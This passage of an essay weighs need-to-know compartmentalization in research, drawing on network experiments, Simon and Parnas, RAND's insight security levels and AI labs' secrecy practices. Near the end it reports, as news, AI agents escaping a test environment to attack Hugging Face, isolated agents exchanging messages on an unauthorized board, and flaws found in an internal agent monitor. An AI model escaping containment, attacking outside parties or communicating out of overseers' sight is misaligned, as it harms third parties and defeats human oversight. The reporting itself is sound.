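The result came out the same way eight times, which makes this evidence stronger in one respect than evidence from a single contest. But the rules made early convergence likely. Participants could not discuss why a model worked or combine parts of two models, and if a change lowered someone's score, the software restored the old model. Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions, and they note that results have conflicted in other studies that relaxed them. Participants could earn at most $10, so the experiment also provides little evidence about people who spend months on a problem.

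### When full sharing wins

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran an experiment with eight patterns of connection and found instead that groups whose patterns spread information faster did better. Brackbill and Centola object that earlier experiments, including this one, did not clearly separate a solution's quality from its popularity and did not use researchers working on complex problems. That may explain the difference, but Brackbill and Centola were defending a conflicting result.

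*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* offers another explanation. In its simulations, either result can appear, depending on how people learn from each other. For a group, copying the leader immediately carries a different risk from using the leader's work as a source of ideas.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) makes a similar point with a newer model. Its simulated groups had ten rounds in which they could first collaborate on new solutions and later copy the best one. If they collaborated for even one round before copying, fully connected groups beat groups linked in a line on both their best and average results. In this model, a group can avoid settling on a solution too early by delaying copying, without limiting who talks to whom.

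The answer also depends on how success is measured. In another model, from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), extra connections always helped a population reach higher levels of development but reduced the number of separate innovations it produced. The average payoff was highest with a moderate number of connections. These models are simulations, so they can show that an explanation is possible, but not how often it applies in a laboratory.

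This helps reconcile the sales-prediction trials with the TopCoder contest. TopCoder's programmers could read an entire program, understand why it worked and take only part of it. They weren't limited to one small change at a time, so they were less likely to get stuck on a popular approach. Most researchers can use a colleague's work in the same way. Early convergence is a real problem, but in the experiment that shows it most clearly, participants couldn't have the conversations that help people get past it.

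### Working apart for a while

Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested a middle course in which people worked separately and then exchanged ideas. According to *Collective minds*, groups of six had to discover three levels of chemical compounds in a virtual task, with each level building on the last. Some groups worked together the whole time, while others split into three pairs and exchanged members twice. The groups that split into pairs got further through the levels.

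The pairs could explore different paths and then combine their discoveries at each exchange. Without the exchanges, each pair would have had only its own discoveries. The result therefore supports temporary separation more than permanent separation, though a short game with six players is very different from a research organization.

Reviews of this research also warn against too much separation. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that too many connections reduce the variety of solutions, but too few prevent people from combining them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* adds that very fragmented groups can lose knowledge altogether. It describes a population of BaYaka hunter-gatherers in Congo who together knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew all of them. A group can manage well without anyone knowing everything if its members can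 ask each other.

Need-to-know rules block that kind of exchange. In Brackbill and Centola's ten-person groups, a good solution could reach everyone in three steps because each person could copy a neighbor and be copied in turn. Under internal compartmentalization, someone who learns a useful result needs approval to pass it on. Security officials also draw the boundaries based on what an enemy might steal, rather than to preserve different approaches, so they may separate two teams that need each other's results while keeping ten people with the same idea together.

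Privacy from managers is easier to defend. Ethan Bernstein, a professor at Harvard Business School, found in a factory experiment that workers produced more when managers could not watch them. This fits Joseph and Poznansky's idea that hiding an experiment from a superior can let a researcher take a useful risk. Factory work is more repetitive than research, so the effect may differ in size in research. But a team can have this privacy while its members still see all of each other's work.

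The experiments support a much milder form of internal compartmentalization than a need-to-know rule. Teams may do better if they develop their ideas separately before comparing them. A laboratory can arrange this without security clearances by giving three teams the same problem for a month and then bringing them together.

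## Why machine learning research is harder to divide than aircraft engineering

Keeping two teams apart does more harm the more often each needs something the other knows. An aircraft designer who buys an engine needs to know its thrust, weight and mounting points, and the engine's maker needs to know the speed and altitude at which it will run. They need to tell each other little else. Pratt & Whitney could have modified the U-2's engine without knowing which country the aircraft would photograph.

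Teams in a machine learning laboratory usually need more from each other than teams of aircraft engineers do, and they often can't tell in advance what they will need. Two classic papers help explain the difference, though neither is about secrecy.

### Systems that nearly come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American social scientist and early AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* when its main parts affect one another weakly but not negligibly. His example was a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room evens out within hours, while the whole building takes days. Someone studying one room for an afternoon can therefore ignore the others, and even over a week would need only one thermometer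 reading from each of them.

A project that divides this well can keep its teams apart for weeks and let them exchange summaries.

Simon also explained why such systems are quicker to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable units of about ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, so an interruption undoes little of his work. If there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time they add a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Aircraft builders work more like Hora, because an engine that has passed its tests is still good if the wing turns out badly.

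His other example, about searching for an answer, is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone guessing at random would try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations before it opened. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, opening it takes only about 500 tries. The right setting for one dial doesn't depend on the others, so the dials can be set one at a time.

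### What a programmer doesn't need to know

The computer scientist David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, considered how to divide a program among groups of programmers so that they could work "with little need for communication". His example was a small program that makes an index. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line of text to the end and prints all the resulting versions in alphabetical order. A reader can then look up a line by any word in it.

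Most programmers would divide this job by its steps. One group would write the code that reads the text, and other groups would write the code that shifts the words, sorts the lines and prints them. But all this code would use the same tables in the computer's memory. If anyone wanted to store the letters differently, every group would have to change its part. The groups would also have to design the tables together before they could start their own work.

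Parnas preferred to give one group sole charge of storing the text. The others could use its code to get, for example, the third letter of the second word in line nine, without knowing how or where it was stored. A change in storage would then affect only that group. He called this *information hiding*. Each part of the program should hide a decision that is likely to change, and its interface should reveal as little as possible about how it works.

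Parnas also tried this with students. In *Modularization by Information Hiding*, he describes a class project with five parts and five groups of four people, who received only limited information. Each person wrote one part, using the same specification as everyone else with that part. This produced four versions of each part, and so 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. The class tested 25 of them and made them work. IBM had done the opposite on its OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, giving every programmer a copy of a project workbook that grew to more than 10,000 pages. The project's manager defended this at first but later conceded that Parnas was right.

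This is good evidence for internal compartmentalization. People who know little about one another's work can make parts that fit together if somebody writes a good specification. Parnas could write one because he knew exactly what the finished program had to do. Even so, he later decided that he had got one interface wrong. It fixed the order of the shifted lines, although the other parts didn't need a fixed order, and this ruled out some better designs.

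Parnas also had a different purpose from a security officer's. He hid details to save people the trouble of learning them, while security rules keep details from people who may have a good reason to ask.

### Where an aircraft divides

Aircraft engineers can usually write the kind of specification Parnas needed. The customer settles the height, speed and load early, and the designers turn these into figures for each part. If those figures don't change, a supplier can work on its part for months without hearing about the rest. Engineers also understand the physics well enough to test many parts separately, like Simon's clicking dials. An engine maker can run an engine in a chamber of thin, cold air and expect roughly the same performance in flight.

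Some aircraft engineering problems are also hard to divide. The A-12's inlet trouble arose where the airflow around the aircraft met the engine, and the F-117's shape determined what its flight controls had to do. Even the U-2's camera designer had to ask Kelly Johnson for six more inches of space.

Engineers at Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney handled such problems by talking to each other directly, so the Blackbird isn't evidence that they could have solved them in separate compartments. But they could usually tell where two parts would interfere with each other. An engine, for example, greatly affects the inlet and the fuel tanks but barely affects the camera window.

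### Data, architecture and training

The main choices in building a language model are its *architecture* (the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output), its training data, and its training recipe (the procedure and settings computers use to adjust the model's weights to fit the data). These choices are hard to separate, even though different teams often make them.

To begin with, they draw on the same computing budget. A common rule of thumb for language models is

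C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of arithmetic operations needed for training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. If the budget is fixed and the data team doubles D, the architecture team has to halve N. A manager could divide the budget between them, much as an aircraft designer allots each part a share of the weight. The difficulty is knowing what the best division is, and researchers have changed their minds about it. In July 2026 the American research organization RAND published a study of how to protect this kind of knowledge, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Among its examples of valuable insights is the finding that laboratories had often made their models too big and given them too little data.

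Other interactions are less predictable. Suppose a model scores 70 with its current data and recipe. The data team tries a new mixture of data with the old recipe, and the score falls to 68. The training team tries a new recipe with the old data and gets 69. Both teams drop their ideas, although the new data and the new recipe together would have scored 78. Researchers do meet this problem in practice. For example, storing numbers with fewer digits speeds up training, but can make it unstable unless the recipe also scales those numbers differently.

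The goal can also change during the work, because a result often proves useful for something its inventors weren't trying to do. Researchers introduced the *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models, mainly as a better way to translate text. Another group trained software using people's judgments of which of two attempts was better, and tested the technique on video games and simulated robots. It later became a standard way to get chatbots to follow instructions. A security officer deciding who should have access to the robot project would have had little reason to include anyone who worked on language.

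Failed experiments are valuable for a similar reason. The security and AI experts whom RAND consulted discussed the importance of knowing what does not work. If one team spends a month finding out that an idea fails, another team that hears about it can save the month and the computing time. Laboratories rarely say how much they spend on such experiments, but the amounts may be large. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for one of its models at $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded all the earlier experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

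Laboratories tend to organize teams around the steps of making a model, from collecting data to training the model and running it for customers. This is convenient, but most programmers would have divided Parnas's index the same way. If a laboratory turns those teams into compartments, it will probably separate the people who have the most to tell each other.

### How much of the work can still be divided

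The difference from aircraft engineering is a matter of degree. Machine learning researchers have an advantage over Johnson's engineers because they can often test an idea on a small model and get a numerical score within hours or days, without risking a pilot. A team with a reliable score needs less advice from colleagues. But an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and a score measures how well a whole combination worked without identifying which part to change. Sharing can also help even when scores are available. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, every program got an automatic score, and the programmers who could read one another's code still did better.

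Much of the work at a leading laboratory is also large-scale engineering. Engineers spread a model's working memory over thousands of chips, keep the machines running, and find cheaper ways to answer customers' requests. An engineer speeding up a standard calculation needs to know the size and format of the numbers, but not which books the model was trained on. This kind of work may be about as easy to divide as work on an aircraft. A laboratory could separate it from the rest with little loss and keep the teams that choose the data, architecture and training recipe together.

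It could also borrow Parnas's method. The training team could keep its recipe secret and let the data team submit samples of data and get back a score for each. The data team would learn which sample was best without seeing the recipe. This would use more computing time than a conversation, and the score wouldn't show why a sample did well. If the right response to a low score was to change the recipe, the data team wouldn't know enough to suggest it.

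### Illustration: who can talk to whom

A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who could talk to each other. Johnson's 23 engineers on the XP-80 made 253 pairs, while a laboratory with 200 researchers has 19,900.

If the laboratory splits its 200 people into ten sealed groups of 20, each group has 190 pairs. That leaves 1,900 of the original 19,900 pairs, or 9.5%.

The share of useful conversations that the laboratory loses depends on how well the groups match the work. It need not be 90%, because most pairs of colleagues would have little to say to each other. If two people in the same group are 20 times as likely to have something useful to discuss as two people in different groups, the sealed groups keep about 68% of the useful pairs. If they are only twice as likely, the groups keep about 17%. The higher figure is more plausible for a nearly decomposable project such as an aircraft.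 Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for a machine learning laboratory.

A compartment of 20 people would be almost as big as the XP-80 team, but it would differ from a small Skunk Works because it would have only a tenth of a model to work on. Johnson's 23 engineers had a whole aircraft to design.

### Illustration: paying twice for the same answer

Suppose four sealed groups have the same list of 100 ideas to test. Each can do 50 runs and picks 50 ideas at random, without knowing what the others picked. The chance that all four groups miss a particular idea is 0.5⁴, or one in 16. On average, the groups will therefore use 200 runs to test about 94 of the 100 ideas.

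| Groups that test an idea | Ideas, on average | Runs used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 0 |
| One | 25 | 25 |
| Two | 37.5 | 75 |
| Three | 25 | 75 |
| Four | 6.25 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

If the groups shared a list of what they had tried, they could test all 100 ideas in 100 runs and have 100 runs left over.

Some of the repeated runs are useful, because a single experiment can give a false result. Suppose that ten of the ideas help, a run detects a good idea 80% of the time, and it gives a false positive for a bad one 10% of the time. Testing each idea once then produces eight real successes and nine false ones. Groups that share their results can use the other 100 runs to test those 17 ideas nearly six more times each, which should expose most of the false ones.

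A sealed group that tests 50 ideas finds about four real successes and four or five false ones, and has no runs left to tell them apart. Other groups have probably tested some of the same ideas, but the sealed group can't see their results. A director who saw all four groups' results could compare them. Repeating experiments protects a laboratory against error only if somebody is allowed to make that comparison, and it works better if people choose what to repeat.

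Assuming that groups choose ideas at random probably overstates the waste. A manager could prevent accidental repetition by giving each group a different 25 ideas. That works for ideas listed at the start, but it doesn't help much with ideas people think of along the way, and two groups reading the same published papers may well think of the same ones.

### Dr. Chen's question

RAND's study sets out five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it and is meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

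| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
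| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level would require but don't recommend one, leaving organizations to decide which insights warrant those measures. For example, a company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

They follow one request through an imaginary company to show what the levels mean in practice. The company's training team has found a recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mixture of data so that her team can decide what data to prioritize next.

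At a company with no compartments and little security, a researcher messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. The researcher also downloads it to her laptop. A thief who gets into any one of those employees' accounts can now steal an insight worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

At level 1 the company has ordinary good security, such as encrypted messages and logins that require more than a password. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe. Any other employee could do the same, and so could anyone who had stolen an employee's login.

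At level 2 she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The company relies on managers to judge who needs what.

Level 3 formalizes this custom. The training team's work gets the codeword ALPINE and the data team's gets SUMMIT, and employees sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment they join. Suppose a researcher with access to ALPINE sends SUMMIT a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a channel that records every transfer, and the system raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT.

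At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Staff mark Dr. Chen's copy so they can trace a leak to her, and they move it between two separately encrypted systems. If she uses the summary in her own document, her computer automatically restricts where that document can go.

By level 5 the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her question through administrators who aren't cleared to understand it. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff working in pairs hand it over on a physical storage device. Nobody may belong to both compartments at once, and anyone who moves between them must first wait out a cooling-off period.

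From level 2 upward, Dr. Chen gets much the same summary. Each higher level makes it harder for a thief to get from her team's systems to the recipe, but it also puts more people and more delay between her and someone who could explain it. She can probably get a follow-up question answered the same day at level 2, while at level 5 every follow-up goes through the whole procedure again.

The summary corresponds to Simon's one thermometer per room. She will learn enough from it if the data and the recipe affect each other weakly, but if the effect is strong, it may leave out the fact that matters without her or its writer knowing. At Oak Ridge, the Army thought it had passed on everything the plant needed, but it had left out the effect of water.

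RAND's example is also fairly easy, because Dr. Chen already knows what to ask and that the training team has the answer. It would be harder if she had instead noticed something odd in the data that would have given the training team a better recipe. From level 3 upward, she would have to guess that ALPINE could use the observation and get permission to send it, without knowing what ALPINE was doing.

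### What the experts agreed on

RAND's researchers concede that restricting people to one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little trouble, level 3 to be noticeable, and levels 4 and 5 to change how a laboratory operates. Level 4 forbids AI coding assistants that run on outside machines and restricts foreign travel. Level 5 forbids working remotely on protected insights and may require staff to live on the site. In effect, level 5 would combine the isolation of Los Alamos with the internal compartments that Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to do without.

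The study drew on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten sent in their answers. They argued a good deal about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. But both those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its drawbacks generally accepted that it was needed and that the drawbacks would be serious. They disagreed about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks in a particular organization.

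The experts' agreement about the drawbacks of tighter security is informed opinion, not a measurement. Most of them worked in security, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. They rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well each defense would work, and the researchers calculated the gap between the two. RAND did not measure how much research a laboratory would lose at any of its security levels. A laboratory choosing between levels 3 and 4 can therefore look up in some detail what the extra security is supposed to stop, but it has to guess how much that security will slow its work.

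### Small enough to say aloud

Secrecy protects machine learning research less well than it protected aircraft, so a laboratory may have less reason to accept its serious drawbacks. Algorithmic insights are harder to guard, partly because many are so short. RAND's experts described insights that a person could explain in a 30-minute call. Some of the most important, including the central idea of the transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

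A spy who learned in 1960 that Lockheed was making an aircraft out of titanium would have learned something valuable, but not how to build one. Lockheed's own workers had the metal and the drawings, and they still had to find out how to drill titanium. Much of what the Skunk Works knew was in its tools and its mechanics' skills, which a spy could not easily take. By contrast, a thief may be able to use a machine learning insight with only a few lines of code and some computers they already have.

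To steal model weights, a thief has to move a great deal of data without anyone noticing. But an insight may exist in code, meeting notes, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Researchers who change jobs take it with them, and may not realize it is secret. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a laboratory's code may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team.

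The theft of a single research idea could be a large loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole an idea that halved the requirement again would gain about eight months of average progress. A good training method can also improve every model the thief builds afterward, while stolen weights provide only one working model.

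Some insights are too long to pass on in conversation. A complete training system, for example, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief also needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use what he has stolen, though he could sell it to someone who has them. And a laboratory can't hide every insight by guarding its staff, because outsiders can infer some techniques from how a product behaves.

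Unfortunately, some of the most valuable insights are short. A short, widely useful insight is easy to steal, but it is also easy to share with colleagues and likely to help many of them. If a rule keeps it from a spy on another team, the rest of that team can't use it either.

How long an insight is worth protecting depends on how soon someone else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The isolated buildings that level 5 requires could take years to complete, so a laboratory would have to commit to them long before it knew which insights they would protect.

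## What AI laboratories keep secret and how their research has fared

AI companies have already tried some of these restrictions. By the time Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading laboratories had almost no separation between teams, Anthropic had begun keeping some secrets from its own staff. OpenAI did the same with a model it released that September.

### Need-to-know at Anthropic

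Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 how the company protected its "compute multipliers", changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as extra computing power. Anthropic told employees about each one only if they needed to know. Very few people could therefore leak all the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to the practice of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and he encouraged other companies to copy it. He said that if everyone at a company of 1,000 knew every secret, he could guarantee that it had both a leaker and a spy.

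Some invented figures show what such a rule can achieve. Suppose each of the 1,000 employees has a 0.2% chance of leaking in a given year and leaks everything he or she knows. If all of them know a secret, the chance that it gets out that year is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

If only 20 people know a secret, the chance that it leaks is about 4%. But if the company divides its secrets among 50 separate groups of 20, the chance that at least one leaks is still 86%, because the same 1,000 people work there. Compartments limit how much each leak reveals, but they don't make a leak less likely.

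Amodei had introduced these measures at Anthropic, a company of about 150 people, only in the previous few months. He didn't say whether they had slowed any research, and he admitted that a state could steal the company's model weights if it made the theft a top priority.

Anthropic is more open with its staff about other sensitive matters. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its security and safety goals, after removing passages that would expose intellectual property or help an attacker. Every full-time employee gets the complete version. The company says many of the goals require people from different departments to work together, which would be difficult if they couldn't read the plan.

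### OpenAI's tents

The Financial Times made OpenAI's secrecy system public in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarizes that article, the company called the practice "tenting", and employees had to be cleared for a project before they could see its code and data or discuss it with the team. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of o1, codenamed Strawberry, which employees could discuss only with colleagues who also had access.

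One person told the Financial Times that secrecy at OpenAI "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The restrictions reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. The same person said OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to the particular things they needed.

Part of the trouble was therefore that the tents were too broad. If one permission covers everything about a project, a manager who wants a colleague's help with one problem has to reveal the whole project or nothing. Narrower permissions are better, but somebody must then work out what each colleague needs to know. Nobody has said how much time OpenAI lost.

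The o1 model is nonetheless a good example for defenders of compartments. It was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and other laboratories soon built similar ones. A company can evidently develop something new and important inside a compartment. But the accounts don't establish when OpenAI restricted access to the project. If it did so after early experiments had gone well, the most exploratory work took place under looser rules. People inside the compartment could also talk to each other, as Kelly Johnson's designers could.

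OpenAI didn't keep its lead in reasoning models for long. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, another reasoning model, and published its method. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its models partly on the output of OpenAI's models, a technique called *distillation*. Limiting which employees know about a project offers little protection against distillation, because the information comes from the product.

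### A trial of isolated networks

OpenAI also disconnected some of its systems from outside networks and blocked others from accessing the internet without approval. These measures protect a company from outsiders and don't have to stop colleagues from talking to each other, but they can still slow research. A researcher on an isolated network can't simply download a new tool or paste in code from a public website.

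In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under what it calls extreme security practices. It had spent most of its effort running real workloads in isolated environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity. It had put less effort into physical security because other work took priority.

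Anthropic's public roadmap does not include an estimate of the cost of isolating its networks. The company plans to begin with some of the systems that run finished models. These are probably easier to isolate than the systems researchers use, since running a finished model requires far less outside access than doing research. Even a good estimate would leave out the cost of keeping one team's results from another, which isolated networks don't require.

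### Fewer papers

AI companies used to publish far more than most technology firms. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that for about a decade these companies attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. The companies benefited too. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published.

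According to Albergotti, the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led AI companies to treat their research results as commercial secrets. By early 2024, Google was sharing little about how its Gemini models worked, and OpenAI released very little about its most advanced research. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but, for competitive reasons, hold back findings about capabilities. Meta was the exception among the large companies. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that big companies still published many papers, but these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

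Google DeepMind later placed formal restrictions on publishing. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, cites a Financial Times article from that April that reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. Researchers also had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former employees said the company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals.

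A six-month embargo is much shorter than the 36 years the government kept Lockheed's stealth report classified, but AI research moves faster. At the rate of improvement RAND cited, the computing power needed for a given result falls by about 40% in six months, so a paper may be partly out of date before outsiders can read it.

People who have worked at OpenAI give conflicting accounts of how much of its safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that it published most of the research relevant to the gravest risks, though he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pressure not to publish. Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback on several projects. The forum post also offers an innocent explanation, that busy teams may not think a good paper is worth the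 time it takes to write.

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally despite the secrecy. Laboratories whose researchers swap ideas socially and change employers are much less secret than their publication lists suggest, so their success is weak evidence of how they would do if researchers stopped talking.

Exploratory research can also suffer for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) quotes former employees who found it hard to get resources for anything except the company's main projects. One said that people doing other research felt like second-class citizens. Jerry Tworek, who had led the company's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 after seven years to explore research that he said was hard to do there. He wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data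 without losing what they learned earlier. Someone who counted OpenAI's unusual projects before and after it tightened security might therefore blame the security for the effects of a funding decision.

### Small closed teams and an open rival

A laboratory can avoid keeping secrets among its own staff if it stays small. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan may work for years without giving outsiders any way to judge its methods.

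In 2025 Meta formed TBD Lab, a small group within its AI division, to build its most advanced models, and recruited from rivals with enormous pay offers. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which Axios called the company's first AI model under Alexandr Wang, the head of the division. Meta had changed the people, the budget and the organization at once, so the model's quality can't show whether separating the team helped.

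DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1's weights and an account of how it had trained the model. Publication tells us little about how staff treat each other, but in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had no separate departments, that anyone with an idea could use its computers without approval, and that people could join any project that interested them. He was describing his own company, before R1 made it famous.

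DeepSeek has since become less open in at least one way. It makes employees hand in their passports and no longer lets them travel freely abroad, according to The Decoder. If that is right, the company now publishes some of its methods while closely guarding the people who developed them. These policies are compatible because researchers also know what failed, what the company is trying next and how to make the published methods work.

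DeepSeek suggests that a laboratory can be open and do well, but it is weaker evidence that openness caused its success. It also had talented staff and a rich parent company, and it could learn from others' models and papers.

### Faster progress with fewer papers

The best AI models have improved faster even as laboratories have published less, so secrecy has not stopped AI research. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score on this index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, using data through December 2025.

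During the same period, companies spent far more on computing power, investors gave them the money to hire more researchers, and laboratories learned to improve models by having them practice on problems with checkable answers. Any of these changes could have sped up progress even if secrecy was slowing it down, so it would be a mistake to credit secrecy for the progress.

For example, suppose a laboratory's computing power triples every year, and better methods triple what it can do with each unit of that power. Its effective computing power then grows ninefold a year. Now suppose new funding raises the growth in computing power to fivefold a year, but secrecy slows the improvement in methods to 2.5-fold. Effective computing power then grows 12.5-fold a year. An outsider would see faster progress, although the researchers were finding improvements more slowly than before.

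Separating these effects would require comparing laboratories with similar money and staff but different secrecy rules. The leading American companies all became more secretive in the same few years. DeepSeek stayed more open, but it had less computing power and worked under American restrictions on chip exports. There are also too few leading laboratories for their other differences to average out.

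The trend still counts against the claim that secrecy stops research. Several of the most secretive AI companies produced a long series of better models over more than two years. A critic of secrecy has to argue that they would have done even better if they had published more, which is possible but a much weaker claim.

The laboratories relied partly on earlier openness, and the trend in an index of the best models doesn't measure what academics failed to discover. Josh Albrecht, the chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, told Albergotti that the most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities, and that the new secrecy had put "a damper on academic investigations". Gross's study of wartime patents found that secrecy reduced later inventions by outsiders, so the damage from AI secrecy is likely to appear outside the laboratories and after a delay.

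The trend is also mostly evidence about not publishing, rather than about secrecy within laboratories. Laboratories have revealed too little about how they keep secrets between teams for anyone to say which advances came from teams sealed off from their colleagues and which came from people who talked freely.

### What AI agents carry between compartments

Need-to-know rules are based on the assumption that people do the work, which is no longer safe at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. All of these findings come from Anthropic and concern its own product.

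Agents now have more access, as well as working for longer. Feedbagel's *How Anthropic contains Claude's expanding access across its products* quotes Anthropic as saying that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

Suppose an engineer's agent can read every team's files, and she asks it why a training run keeps failing. The agent finds that another team had the same problem and applies that team's unpublished fix. The engineer now knows the fix, though she has broken no rule and may not realize that it was secret.

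The agent can't find the fix if the company confines it to her compartment. It may spend the night repeating experiments that the other team's agent ran last month. Sealed groups of people waste effort this way too, but agents can repeat failed experiments much faster, and each run uses expensive computing power.

RAND's fourth security level bars coding assistants that run on someone else's machines. A company that makes its own model can comply by running it in its own building, but a smaller laboratory that depends on another company's assistant would have to give it up or accept a worse one.

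Agents do have one advantage over people in keeping secrets. A laboratory can give an agent access for a single task and then erase its working memory, whereas an employee who leaves a compartment still remembers what she learned there. Erasing the memory doesn't protect the secret if the agent has written notes elsewhere, or if the laboratory later trains a model on records of the agent's work, since the secret may then end up in the weights.

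An agent could act as a go-between, reading the work of two sealed teams and telling a security officer when one had found something the other needed. That would help someone in Dr. Chen's position, who had a useful observation but didn't know whom to tell. But the agent would have access to both teams' secrets, so anyone who tricked it into revealing them could get both sets at once.

Anthropic's monitoring plans raise the same difficulty. By January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by insiders, "both human and AI". The monitoring system would need access to every compartment. Monitoring would make theft easier to notice, but the central records would be very valuable to a thief.

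People probably can't do this monitoring themselves. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. AI monitors can also miss things. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on a three-week trial of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities.

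AI agents may also break out of their compartments. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. To keep agents in separate compartments, a laboratory therefore needs barriers that they can't get through.

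### Evaluators inside the fence

Johnson's thirteenth rule called for strict control of outsiders' access to a project. AI companies now let a few outsiders in to check whether their models are dangerous, and have been arguing about what these people may say afterward.

In September 2026 Amodei said that outside evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

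Both companies disputed part of this. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text. Anthropic's position seems to have softened between October 5 and October 8.

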